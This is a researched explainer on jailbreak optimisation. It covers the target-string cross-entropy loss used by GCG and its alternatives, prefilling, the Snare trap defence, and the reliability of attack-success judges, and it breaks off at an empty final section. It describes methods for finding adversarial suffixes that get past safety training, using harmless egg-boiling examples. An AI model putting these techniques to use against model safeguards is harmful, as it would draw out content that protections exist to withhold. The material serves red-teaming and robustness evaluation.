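# Target-string cross-entropy and its alternatives in jailbreak optimisation: does the loss track attack success?

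## What a jailbreak optimiser minimises, and why

A large language model continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next. Chatbots generate their replies this way.

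Before release, developers usually train the model further to decline harmful requests. Researchers who study attacks call the result an *aligned model*, using the term in a narrow sense. A *jailbreak* is an attempt to get round that training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines it as submitting a modified version of a forbidden request to draw out an on-topic answer. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, often as role play. Since 2023 researchers have also automated the work, using programs that alter the prompt a little at a time and compute a number after each change to judge whether it helped. In most such programs, the number measures how likely the model is to open its answer with a fixed phrase such as "Sure, here is". The evidence is mixed on whether improving this number leads to harmful answers more often.

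### Refusals, suffixes and access

Aligned models usually begin their refusals with one of a few stock phrases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. These openings can prevent most harmful answers even in the base versions of these model families, which have had no safety training. The paper showed this by *prefilling*, which means writing the first words of a model's answer for it. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without prefilling, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4%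 to 1.0%.

If the opening words matter this much, an attacker will want to change them. The usual tool is an *adversarial suffix*, a string of tokens that a search program finds and appends to the unchanged request. The suffix often looks like gibberish. *Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that with a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, a suffix of twenty tokens has over $10^{100}$ possible forms. That is too many to search by blind trial and error, so the program needs a score that shows which of two failing suffixes came closer to working.

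The score an optimiser can compute depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker with *white-box access* has the model's weights, as anyone who downloads an open model does. They can compute the probability of any continuation, as well as gradients, which show how a small change in the input would raise or lower a chosen number. An attacker with *black-box access* sees only what a service returns, which is sometimes only the generated text. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026), a toolkit that provides such search methods through one interface, treats access as a constraint on which methods an attacker can run.

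### Target-string cross-entropy

Call the request $x$, the suffix $s$, and the fixed opening that the attacker wants $y^\star = (y^\star_1, \dots, y^\star_H)$, a string of $H$ tokens. This opening is the *target string*. The standard score is the negative log-probability that the model gives to it:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y^\star \mid x \oplus s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\left(y^\star_i \mid x \oplus s,\; y^\star_1, \dots, y^\star_{i-1}\right)$$

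The sign $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. Each term is the negative log-probability of the next target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. The sum is the *target-string cross-entropy*, which some implementations divide by $H$ to get an average per token. The cross-entropy is zero when the model is certain to produce the target, and it grows without limit as the target's probability approaches zero.

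As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model to decline questions about cooking. The request is "How do I boil an egg?" and the target is "Sure, here", which we assume the model splits into three tokens. The table gives invented probabilities for the plain request and for the request with a suffix that partly undoes this training.

| Target token | Probability, plain request | $-\log p$ | Probability, with suffix | $-\log p$ |
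|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| , | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| here | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Whole string | 0.00045 | 7.71 | 0.09 | 2.41 |

The suffix lowers the loss from 7.71 to 2.41, or from 2.57 to 0.80 per token, and all of the reduction comes from the first word. This is typical of a model that refuses in its opening tokens. The loss also covers only the tokens up to "here", so a reply that continued "is a poem about the sea" would score the same as one that continued with cooking instructions. A perfect set of instructions that began "Place the egg in cold water" would not improve the score.

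### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method that made this loss standard. GCG improves a suffix by swapping one token at a time. At each step, the gradient of the loss gives a quick estimate, for every position in the suffix, of which replacement tokens would lower the loss most. The program draws a random batch of swaps from these shortlists, computes the true loss for each, keeps the swap with the lowest loss, and repeats. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, worked similarly but chose a single position before testing replacements. Testing swaps across all positions worked much better in practice. To find a *universal* suffix, one that also works on requests outside the search, the researchers summed the losses for several requests, each with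 its own target string, and added new requests only once the suffix worked on the earlier ones. A suffix fitted to 25 requests this way succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search.

Such percentages are *attack success rates* (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the model's response as harmful. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. Zou and colleagues counted a response as a success if it made a reasonable attempt at the task, which sometimes took human judgement. *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (Zhang and Wei, 2024), which adds a running average of past gradients to GCG, counted any response without stock refusal words such as "sorry" as a success. Judges make mistakes, so two success rates are comparable only if their judges are comparable.

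The optimiser uses the loss to guide its search, and the ASR measures how often the resulting attacks succeed. In one of the GCG paper's two tests, the loss closely matches what the ASR measures, because the task was to make the model print an exact string and the loss was the negative log-probability of that string. In the other test, any answer that complied with the request counted as a success, so the loss was a *surrogate loss*, an easily computed quantity that the program minimises in place of the real goal.

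### Why an opening stands in for harm

The real goal is easy to write down. In the notation above, and following Du and colleagues, the attacker wants the suffix that maximises

$$\Pr_{R \sim p(\cdot \mid x \oplus s)}\left[J(x, R) = 1\right]$$

where $R$ is a response that the model generates and $J$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for a successful jailbreak and 0 otherwise. Gradient search cannot work on this directly. Generating a response means choosing tokens, and a choice either stays the same or flips when the probabilities shift slightly. The same goes for a yes-or-no verdict. There is no slope to follow.

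The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) explain this in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* for an attack that tries to make a model produce toxic text. To judge a long response, the program has to generate it token by token, with one pass through the network for each, and then carry the gradient back through all of those passes. A fixed target needs only one pass because every target token is available in advance. GCG tests a batch of swaps at each step, so a fixed target saves computation on every swap in the batch. The attacker also can't add up the probabilities of all harmful answers, because a request has combinatorially many of them, as Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) note in *AdvPrefix*.

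Carlini and colleagues optimised only the start of the response, because they had observed that a model that begins with harmful output goes on to emit more without further help from the attacker. Their target was a short piece of toxic text. Zou and colleagues replaced it with an affirmative opening that repeats the request. A complete harmful answer as the target would fit only one request and fix one wording where many would serve, perhaps one the model is unlikely to use. A target of just "Sure" would constrain the response too little. A suffix could instruct the model to forget the question and tell a joke, which would make "Sure" very likely but leave the original request unanswered. Restating the request in the opening ties the answer to it. The researchers expected that once this opening was the model's most likely reply, the model would go on to comply.

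Wei and colleagues suggested why an affirmative opening should lead a model to comply. In the ordinary text that models first learn to predict, a refusal seldom follows an eager yes, so after such an opening this training favours an answer. Their evidence came from hand-written prompts that told GPT-4 to begin with a given phrase. An enthusiastic phrase led the model to answer requests that it would normally decline, but the effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the phrase with "Hello!".

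Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of aligned models with those of their base models along the text of harmful answers. The probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that, so an aligned model that gets past those tokens behaves much like a model without safety training. They also prefilled the first tokens of harmful answers and let the aligned models continue. As the number of prefilled tokens grew, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

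This is good evidence that a model tends to continue a harmful answer once it has started one, but weaker evidence for the step that GCG relies on. The prefilled tokens came from actual harmful answers, and the toxic targets in the earlier work were also harmful, whereas "Sure, here is" followed by the user's own request contains no help. Even with harmful tokens prefilled, "over 50%" leaves many cases in which the model did not go on to cause harm.

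Whether a compliant opening leads to a compliant answer also depends on how developers train their models, and training methods have changed. Zhu and colleagues found that when GCG attacks on Gemma-2 failed, the model had rarely refused outright. It tended to give an incomplete or unfaithful answer, often after starting with the target phrase. Some newer training methods aim to produce such resistance. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes one that lowers the probability of unsafe tokens well into the response. Between the 20th and the 100th token, it suppressed them on average 2.7 times as much as a standard preference-training method did, and the models resisted prefilling better. As such training becomes more common, a compliant opening becomes a weaker predictor of the rest of the answer.

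### The loss in current use

The loss remains standard despite this. *TAO-Attack* (2026) calls the negative log-probability of a fixed opening "the standard jailbreak loss function", though it then proposes a two-stage replacement. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) presents GCG, with the same objective, as the representative attack of its kind. Ben-Tov and Sharif used the loss to compare fourteen search methods on models as recent as Google's Gemma 4.

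In the attack paper *Breadth Beats Depth* (September 2026), Xiao, Wei and colleagues criticise the target-string loss but still use it. They observe that when a classifier already gives the wanted label for an example, that example contributes little further loss, so the optimiser can move on to harder ones. With a target string, the model may already comply with a request while the loss for that request stays well above zero, so the search keeps working on it. To address this, they favour suffixes that do well on the requests with the highest loss, though they still measure each request's loss as the cross-entropy of an affirmative opening.

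Defenders also use target-string cross-entropy. Snare, the defence that Du and colleagues propose, fine-tunes a model to mislead the attacker's search. The defender picks a set of rare "trap" tokens, then trains the model so that a suffix containing one has a lower loss than a similar suffix without one, and so that the gradients favour trap tokens as swaps. Training also keeps the loss on trapped suffixes above a floor, so that the search settles on suffixes that look promising but don't work. The model learns to answer trapped suffixes with a safe reply that contains no refusal, which fools attackers who stop searching once the refusals stop. If a trapped suffix does succeed, the defender can detect it by its rare tokens.

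Across five suffix attacks on three models, the average attack success rate fell from 0.53 to 0.01 with the defence. The 0.01 overstates the protection, because the researchers count only the successes that the defender fails to trace. When the traced ones are included, 8.27% of attacks on the defended models still produced a jailbreak, which is still a large improvement.

Du and colleagues call the cross-entropy an "analytical surrogate" and do not claim that every attacker minimises it. They argue that all such attacks, however they find their suffixes, exploit regions of the input space where the model gives harmful completions a high probability, and that the formula captures those regions. But the formula only captures regions where one chosen string is likely, so the argument relies on the doubtful assumption that a likely target string and a harmful completion occur together. Snare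 did hold up against attacks that use no gradients, which supports the argument.

### What a failed attack can mean

Developers and outside testers run these attacks to measure how robust a model is. A low ASR has at least three possible causes. The model may be robust, the search may have missed suffixes with a low loss, or the search may have found such suffixes but the loss predicted harm poorly.

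Weak search has misled people before. Carlini and colleagues built test cases that they knew had a successful adversarial input, because they had found one by brute force, and the best text attacks of the time still missed it. They concluded that the failure of such attacks does not prove that a model is safe. GCG appeared a month later and broke the same family of models. Xiao and colleagues then raised GCG's success on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 43.7% to 78.7% by spreading the effort over many short runs and choosing better among the results.

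A weak objective is harder to notice because the search appears to be succeeding. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) report a case in which GCG got Gemma 1.1 7B to open with the target phrase more than 60% of the time. Judged by the loss, the attack had nearly succeeded, but the model then completed its answer harmlessly. They call the objective inconsistent, meaning that a better value does not always make a stronger attack.

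They then kept GCG's search and settings but replaced the objective with one that rewards any harmful response the model can produce. They tried both versions on a Llama 3 model with circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to generate harmful content. The ASR was 2% with the affirmative target and 50% with the new objective. A tester who had run only the standard attack would have attributed the 2% ASR to the defence.

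## What theory says a loss must do to track success

The standard loss was a poor guide to attack success for the model with circuit breaking. A good guide would improve exactly when a harmful answer became more likely, as the probability of a harmful answer does by definition. Comparing target-string cross-entropy with that probability shows what the cross-entropy leaves out.

### The ideal objective

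Zhu and colleagues start from the set $\mathcal{Y}_x$ of all responses that the judge would count as harmful for a request $x$. Their "oracle objective" adds up the probabilities of everything in the set:

$$\min_{s}\; -\log \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_x} p(y \mid x \oplus s)$$

Because the sum is inside the logarithm, a suffix can reach a good value by making one harmful response very likely or by making thousands of them slightly likely. If the sum were outside, the loss would heavily penalise the suffix for every harmful response that the model rarely gives, and no suffix can make them all likely at once.

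Geisler and colleagues write the goal as an average, the expected score that the judge gives to a response:

$$\max_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim p(\cdot \mid x \oplus s)}\left[J(x, R)\right]$$

With a yes-or-no judge, each harmful response contributes its probability to this average and every other response contributes nothing, so the average equals the sum above. Taking its logarithm doesn't change which suffix is best.

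The second form also allows judges that give scores between 0 and 1. It still equals the probability of harm if the judge is calibrated, meaning that 30% of the responses it scores at 0.3 are harmful, and so on for other scores. Without calibration, the two can differ. Suppose a judge gives 0.4 to any answer that stays on topic but contains nothing usable. A suffix that always produces such answers scores 0.4, which is higher than the score of a suffix that produces a fully harmful answer 30% of the time and a refusal otherwise.

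Geisler and colleagues show that the target-string objective is the special case of this average in which the only response sampled is the target string and the judge always gives it the maximum score.

### Why nobody can compute it exactly

The sum has too many terms to compute. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that picks each token from its ten most likely candidates, so that a response of only 20 tokens has $10^{20}$ possible forms. Lin and colleagues study the easier question of whether any single harmful response has a probability above some threshold. Finding such a response proves that one exists, but a search that finds nothing may have missed one. The easier question also differs from the ideal objective, because many harmful responses could each fall below the threshold and still together make up a large share of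 the model's output.

Attackers can estimate the average by sampling some responses and judging them. This estimate is unbiased but noisy when harm is rare. If a suffix produces harmful answers 3% of the time, a sample of 25 responses has a 47% chance of containing none, and the suffix will then look no better than a useless one. A search must compare many candidate suffixes at every step, and each would need its own samples. Zhu and colleagues also considered predicting the rest of a response from the model's current state, but existing methods can predict only a few tokens ahead, while a judge often needs hundreds to tell a harmful answer from an empty one. Scoring a fixed opening requires neither sampling responses nor predicting the rest of them.

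Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *NonTextual Target Attack*, try to avoid a fixed target by searching first for the most unsafe response the model could be made to give, and then for a prompt that produces it. They prove that solving both steps exactly also solves the original problem, at least for a version of the model with continuous outputs instead of text. But to run the method, they have to approximate both steps. They replace the requirement that the model can give the response with a penalty for straying from its current output, and the exact match with a squared distance between two sets of scores. The proof doesn't cover these approximations. A prompt could come close to the chosen response by this distance and still produce harmless text.

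### What cross-entropy leaves out

Every response either begins with the target string or doesn't. The probability of harm therefore splits into two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{opening})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{opening}) + P(\text{no opening})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no opening})$$

Here "opening" means that the response begins with the target string, and the bar means "given that". All of these probabilities depend on the suffix, but cross-entropy measures only $P(\text{opening})$, not the two conditional probabilities of harm. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss summed over the target's tokens, then $P(\text{opening}) = e^{-\mathcal{L}}$.

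Either factor in the first part can make an attack fail. When Zhu and colleagues ran GCG with the standard target, it had similarly low success rates on Llama-2 (13.0%) and Gemma-2 (11.2%). Llama-2 refused outright 72.3% of the time, so the main problem there was getting the opening. Gemma-2 refused outright only 4.0% of the time, and the main problem was incomplete and unfaithful answers. Better optimisation of the same loss could help on Llama-2 but would do little on Gemma-2.

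A low loss does guarantee some success if the attacker knows enough about what follows the opening. Dropping the second part of the formula leaves a lower bound:

$$P(\text{harm}) \geq e^{-\mathcal{L}}\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{opening})$$

Suppose at least half of all responses with the target opening are harmful, whatever the suffix. A loss of 0.51 then guarantees a probability of harm of at least 0.30. Without such a minimum, even a loss of zero guarantees nothing, because the probability of harm then equals $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{opening})$, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

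Prefilling gives a rough measurement of this conditional probability. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found near-perfect success rates on most of the recent models it tested, including models that largely resisted the same requests without prefilling. Those rates assume an attacker who can try every prefilling strategy in the study, so they show that some opening usually works but are much weaker evidence about any particular one. The conditional probability may also change once a suffix is present, but Zhu and colleagues found, across four models, that openings with a high success rate under prefilling tended to do well as targets for optimised attacks.

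The search depends more on how the loss ranks suffixes than on any guarantee. If the probabilities of harm with and without the opening are the same for every suffix, and harm is more likely with the opening, then a lower loss always means a higher probability of harm. The ranking is then perfect even if only 5% of the openings lead to harm. It can be wrong when a suffix that makes the opening more likely also changes what follows, for example by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke.

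### A lower loss with less harm

This example reuses the model that declines cooking questions, with "harm" standing for usable instructions on boiling an egg. The table compares two prompts, using invented probabilities.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| P(opening) | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Loss, $-\log P(\text{opening})$ | 0.51 | 3.91 |
| P(harm \| opening) | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| P(harm \| no opening) | 0.01 | 0.30 |
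| Harm from responses with the opening | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Harm from responses without it | 0.004 | 0.294 |
| P(harm) | 0.034 | 0.304 |

Prompt A usually makes the model begin with "Sure, here" and then write something useless, such as a poem about the sea. Prompt B rarely produces those words, but the model often starts directly with "Place the egg in cold water". A search that keeps the prompt with the lower loss would keep A, although B is nearly nine times as likely to get the instructions. Almost all of B's success comes from responses that don't begin with "Sure, here", which the loss doesn't count. If the conditional probabilities stayed the same, reducing A's loss to zero would raise its probability of harm to only 0.05.

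Many evaluations use a single *greedy response*, produced by always taking the most likely next token. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, argue that this overestimates robustness because it ignores the other responses a model might give. For example, prompt B works three times in ten, but its greedy response could well be a refusal, and the evaluation would then record a failure.

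A low enough loss guarantees that the greedy response begins with the target. If the summed loss is below $\log 2$, or about 0.69, as it is for prompt A, the whole target has a probability above 0.5. Each of its tokens must then also have a probability above 0.5, given the ones before it, which makes it the most likely choice at its position. This does not determine whether the rest of the greedy response is harmful.

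### Averages over a long target

Implementations that divide the loss by the number of target tokens add another way to misread it. Take a target of 20 tokens in which the first has a probability of 0.05 and each of the others has a probability of 0.99:

$$\frac{-\log 0.05 - 19 \log 0.99}{20} = \frac{3.00 + 0.19}{20} \approx 0.16$$

If the token that determines whether the model answers or refuses has probability 0.05, and the other 19 target tokens each have probability 0.99, the full opening appears only $0.05 \times 0.99^{19}$ of the time, or about 4%. The average loss is still low enough to suggest success, at 0.16, because the 19 easy tokens offset the hard one. That average corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.85 per token. With a three-token target, the same average would mean that the opening appears 62% of the time.

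The same average loss can also produce different greedy responses. If all 20 tokens had a probability of about 0.85, the average loss would again be 0.16 and the opening would again appear in about 4% of sampled responses. But the greedy response would always begin with the target, whereas in the first case it would almost certainly begin with some other word. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks failed because the loss on the first token stayed high.

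Dividing the loss by the target's length does no harm when the search compares suffixes for one fixed target, because it divides every loss by the same number. But the average is misleading as a sign that an attack has nearly succeeded, or as a way to compare targets of different lengths.

### Misspecified and overconstrained objectives

Zhu and colleagues name the two faults that the decomposition exposes. An objective is *misspecified* if a search can reach a low loss without producing the intended result. Prompt A is an example, because its target opening is likely but seldom leads to a useful answer. An objective is *overconstrained* if it requires more than success does, which makes it needlessly hard to lower. Prompt B is an example, because its useful answers don't begin with the target words. Zhu and colleagues' own example is Llama-3, which tends to begin its answers with "Here"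 and rarely with "Sure". A search for "Sure, here is" therefore has to make "Sure" likely, although the word adds nothing to the answer.

Reducing misspecification tends to worsen overconstraint, and vice versa. A complete harmful answer can't be misspecified as a target, because any response containing it is harmful, but it is badly overconstrained. A target of just "Sure" has the opposite problem. Zhu and colleagues found this trade-off when they compared candidate openings. Longer openings tended to lead to harm more often, but they also started with a higher loss. Summing the probabilities of several openings eases the trade-off, because the model then needs to produce only one of them. This objective lies between a single target string and the full sum over harmful responses.

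A tester can find out which fault caused an attack to fail by prefilling the opening, which sets the loss to zero without any search. When Zhu and colleagues did this with the standard target, direct refusals disappeared, but success was not much higher than with GCG because many answers were still incomplete or unfaithful. A better search would not have helped with those requests.

### Consistency and the image-classifier precedent

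Geisler and colleagues took the idea of a *consistent* objective, one whose better values always mean a stronger attack, from research on image classifiers. That research studies *adversarial examples*, images altered imperceptibly so that a classifier mislabels them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain consistency with a thought experiment in which an optimiser is guaranteed to find the best possible value of the loss. If the attack could still fail, the loss is not a good proxy for success.

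The definition is stricter than the thought experiment because it also requires that a lower loss mean a stronger attack. When the target is a complete harmful answer, an optimiser that reached zero loss would always succeed. But of two suffixes with losses above zero, the one with the higher loss could be the stronger attack, because it might make other harmful answers more likely. When the target is only a compliant opening, the loss can fail both requirements. The expected judge score meets both, provided that the judge is right. Geisler and colleagues call it asymptotically consistent because in practice they estimate it from a few sampled responses, using a method called REINFORCE.

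Earlier work on images showed how much the choice of objective matters. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) compared seven candidate functions, each meant to be zero or less exactly when the classifier gives the label the attacker chose. The best one subtracts the chosen label's score from the highest score among the other labels and replaces any negative result with zero, so it stops falling once the chosen label wins. Another reaches zero only when the chosen label has at least half of the total probability. That is stricter than necessary, because a label can win with much less than half when there are ten labels.

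Carlini and Wagner report a threefold difference in quality between the best loss function and the worst, which they identify as cross-entropy. In their detailed results for images of handwritten digits, however, cross-entropy succeeded on every image, while three other candidates often failed. The changes it needed were about a quarter larger on average than those the best function needed. Carlini and Wagner attribute its weakness to its slope, which is tiny near the original image and steep near success, so no fixed balance between lowering the loss and keeping the changes small works well for the whole search.

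In a targeted attack on a classifier, a cross-entropy of zero on the chosen label means that the attack has succeeded, because the label is the goal. In a jailbreak, the target string only stands in for the goal, so zero loss on it does not guarantee success.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on making gradients missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. Those seven had looked robust because standard optimisation could not make progress against them. The researchers broke six completely and one partly by using methods that worked around the bad gradients.

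Tramèr and colleagues describe inconsistency as a separate and deeper problem, since improving the search does not remove it. They broke thirteen published defences and list the consistency of the loss as a theme in five of them. One of these defences gives each label its own detector, chooses the label whose detector has the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is low. To test the defence, its designers searched for changes that raised the highest score among the wrong labels. But an attack can do that by raising every score equally. If the right label scores 5 and the best wrong label scores 2, changing these to 9 and 6 greatly improves the loss, but the defence still chooses the right label.

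Tramèr and colleagues used a loss that raises the score of one chosen wrong label relative to all the others until it is the highest. They repeated the attack for every wrong label and kept the best result. The defence's accuracy under attack fell from 55% to 37%. The 55% figure had overstated the defence's robustness, even though the gradients were not hidden and the original attack was otherwise well designed.

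### How far the argument goes

The algebra shows that loss and success can diverge, but not how often they do. That depends on which suffixes a search visits and how much the conditional probabilities vary among them. Prompts like A and B are possible, but a search might seldom have to choose between two of them.

An inconsistent loss can also work well. Another of the thirteen defences combines three networks and takes a majority vote. As a first attempt, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and attacked the average. They knew this loss was inconsistent, because an attacker needs to fool only two of the three networks. The attack still cut the defence's accuracy to 1.5%. The original evaluation had reported 13.5%, even though it allowed larger changes to the images. The researchers noted that their rules are not absolute.

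For language models, how well the loss tracks attack success may also change as training methods do. Geisler and colleagues expect developers to prioritise blocking the standard affirmative responses, because so many attacks aim for them. If they do, the loss could track success less well on newer models than results from older ones suggest.

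## How reliably attack success is measured

Whether a lower loss brings more successful attacks depends on what counts as success. Suppose a model that declines cooking questions replies "Sure, here is how to boil an egg:" and then stops. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases would count this as a jailbreak, but a person who wanted to boil an egg would not. If a search lowered the loss and produced more replies like this, the loss would seem to track success when measured by the refusal-phrase judge, but not when measured by whether the replies were useful to that person.

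### The main yardsticks

The simplest judge, which Zhang and Wei used, checks the response for stock refusal phrases. The attack counts as successful if the response contains none of them or, in some versions, doesn't begin with one. This check takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same response, but it doesn't test whether the response answers the request.

Most newer judges are language models. HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, uses a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to decide whether a response is an instance of the harmful behaviour described in its input. JailbreakBench, a similar benchmark, uses a general-purpose model with written instructions to give a yes-or-no verdict.

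Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced a graded score. A judging model decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. If the reply to the egg question says only to heat the egg in water for a while, the judging model might give it 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness. These become 0.25 and 0.75, so the score is 0.5. To turn such scores into an ASR, researchers have to choose a cut-off.

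Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses obtained with 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, refusal matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order (its rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.39). HarmBench and StrongREJECT were each off by about 0.01 on average, and their rank correlations were above 0.8.

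Human labels are the usual reference, but people label to different standards. Zhu and colleagues count an incomplete answer as a failed attack. For one of their tests in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) use labels that treat incomplete answers as fulfilling the request. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted partial compliance as harmful, and did the same for unworkable instructions if the model was evidently trying to comply. A judge can therefore agree well with one set of labels and badly with another.

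### How a judge's errors change the success rate

Let $h$ be the true share of harmful responses, $t$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it wrongly counts as harmful. Then

$$\text{reported ASR} = t\,h + f\,(1 - h)$$

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checks a combination of three automated evaluators against 600 human labels. The combined evaluator counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. With these error rates, a true ASR of 50% would be measured as 39%, and a true ASR of 2% as almost 4%. The evaluator would understate any true ASR above about 9% and overstate any below it.

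This calculation assumes fixed error rates. In practice, they vary with the subject (the evaluators missed 33% of successful attacks in biology but only 11.4% in cybersecurity) and with how an attack fails. The second matters more here because lowering the loss changes how attacks fail.

### Judges on GCG's own responses

Zhu and colleagues used GCG with the standard target to attack Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, labelled 800 responses by hand, and compared their labels with the verdicts of three judges, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. On Gemma-2 the true ASR was about 10%, but the judges' highest estimate was nearly 40%, which means roughly three of every four successes counted in that estimate were failures.

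None of the judges scored a direct refusal as a success. The false positives were incomplete answers, such as those that stopped after the opening, and unfaithful ones, such as those that changed the subject or treated the request as a joke. StrongREJECT gave 0.93 out of 1 to a sarcastic answer that turned a violent request into gardening advice, presumably because the advice was specific and convincing.

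| Judge | Agreement with human labels, Llama-2 | Agreement with human labels, Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 93.5% | 76.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 93.0% | 77.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 94.5% | 82.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues' own judge | 94.0% | 86.0% |

The researchers suggest that the older judges do worse on Gemma-2 because their developers built them around older models, whose responses were mostly either plain refusals or plainly harmful. StrongREJECT's figures are somewhat inflated, since the researchers chose its cut-off to fit these same labels. Their own judge is a larger Llama model with instructions that stress completeness and faithfulness. Even its 86.0% agreement with the labels is less impressive than it sounds, because if only 10% of the responses were harmful, a judge that labelled every response harmless would agree 90% of the time.

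### Why refusal matching flatters the loss

Under refusal matching, some of the correlation between loss and success is automatic. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the greedy response begins with the target string, a judge that checks only the beginning counts that response as a success, whatever comes next. A judge that searches the whole response might detect a later refusal, but it won't detect an answer that stops early or goes off topic.

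The next table shows the effect with invented figures for the model that declines cooking questions. In these figures, lowering the loss replaces most refusals with empty answers but does not change the share of usable instructions.

| | Suffixes with a high loss | Suffixes with a low loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 80% | 10% |
| Target opening, then nothing useful | 10% | 80% |
| Usable instructions | 10% | 10% |
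| ASR by refusal matching | 20% | 90% |
| ASR by a judge that accepts 30% of empty answers | 13% | 34% |
| True ASR | 10% | 10% |

Refusal matching would show a strong link between loss and success where none exists, and the better judge would show a weaker but still false one. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar shift from refusals to empty answers in their own attacks as the loss fell.

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) scored responses to GCG attacks by refusal matching and by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which judged their meaning, to measure the gap between the two methods. They used harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and a second set asking for harmful code.

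| Model and requests | ASR by refusal matching | ASR by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, coding | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, coding | 80.6% | 63.4% |

On a third model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, refusal matching was useless because the model's reasoning text rarely contained the listed phrases. GPT-4o classed 4.0% of the AdvBench attacks on this model as successful. The study has no human labels, so GPT-4o's figures are only a stricter estimate, and some of the gap between them and the refusal-matching figures may be due to GPT-4o's errors.

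Tan and colleagues also tried a version of GCG that sometimes accepts a slightly worse suffix to escape dead ends. On Llama-3.2-1B, ASR rose from 68.7% to 73.6% when measured by refusal matching, but barely changed when judged by GPT-4o. They interpreted the rise as a sign that responses had moved closer to the target, but it could be due to chance, since the 68.7% figure had a standard deviation of 5.1 points.

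The choice of judge can also reverse a comparison between attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored eight attacks by checking for refusal phrases, with a fine-tuned classifier, and with a Qwen3 model that followed StrongREJECT's instructions. Two of the attacks were GCG and AutoDAN. AutoDAN also aims for an affirmative opening, but it searches by mutating and recombining prompts. On Vicuna-7B, refusal matching gave GCG a success rate of 90% and AutoDAN 100%. The classifier gave GCG 36% and AutoDAN 4%, while the Qwen3 judge gave GCG 34% and AutoDAN 64%. Without human labels, these figures can't establish which judge was right.

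Refusal matching can greatly overstate an attack's success. Of the eight attacks, the one that translates requests into languages with little training data had the highest average ASR by refusal matching (96.0%) and the lowest by the Qwen3 judge (2.7%). Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's responses to this attack and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

### Newer judges and audits

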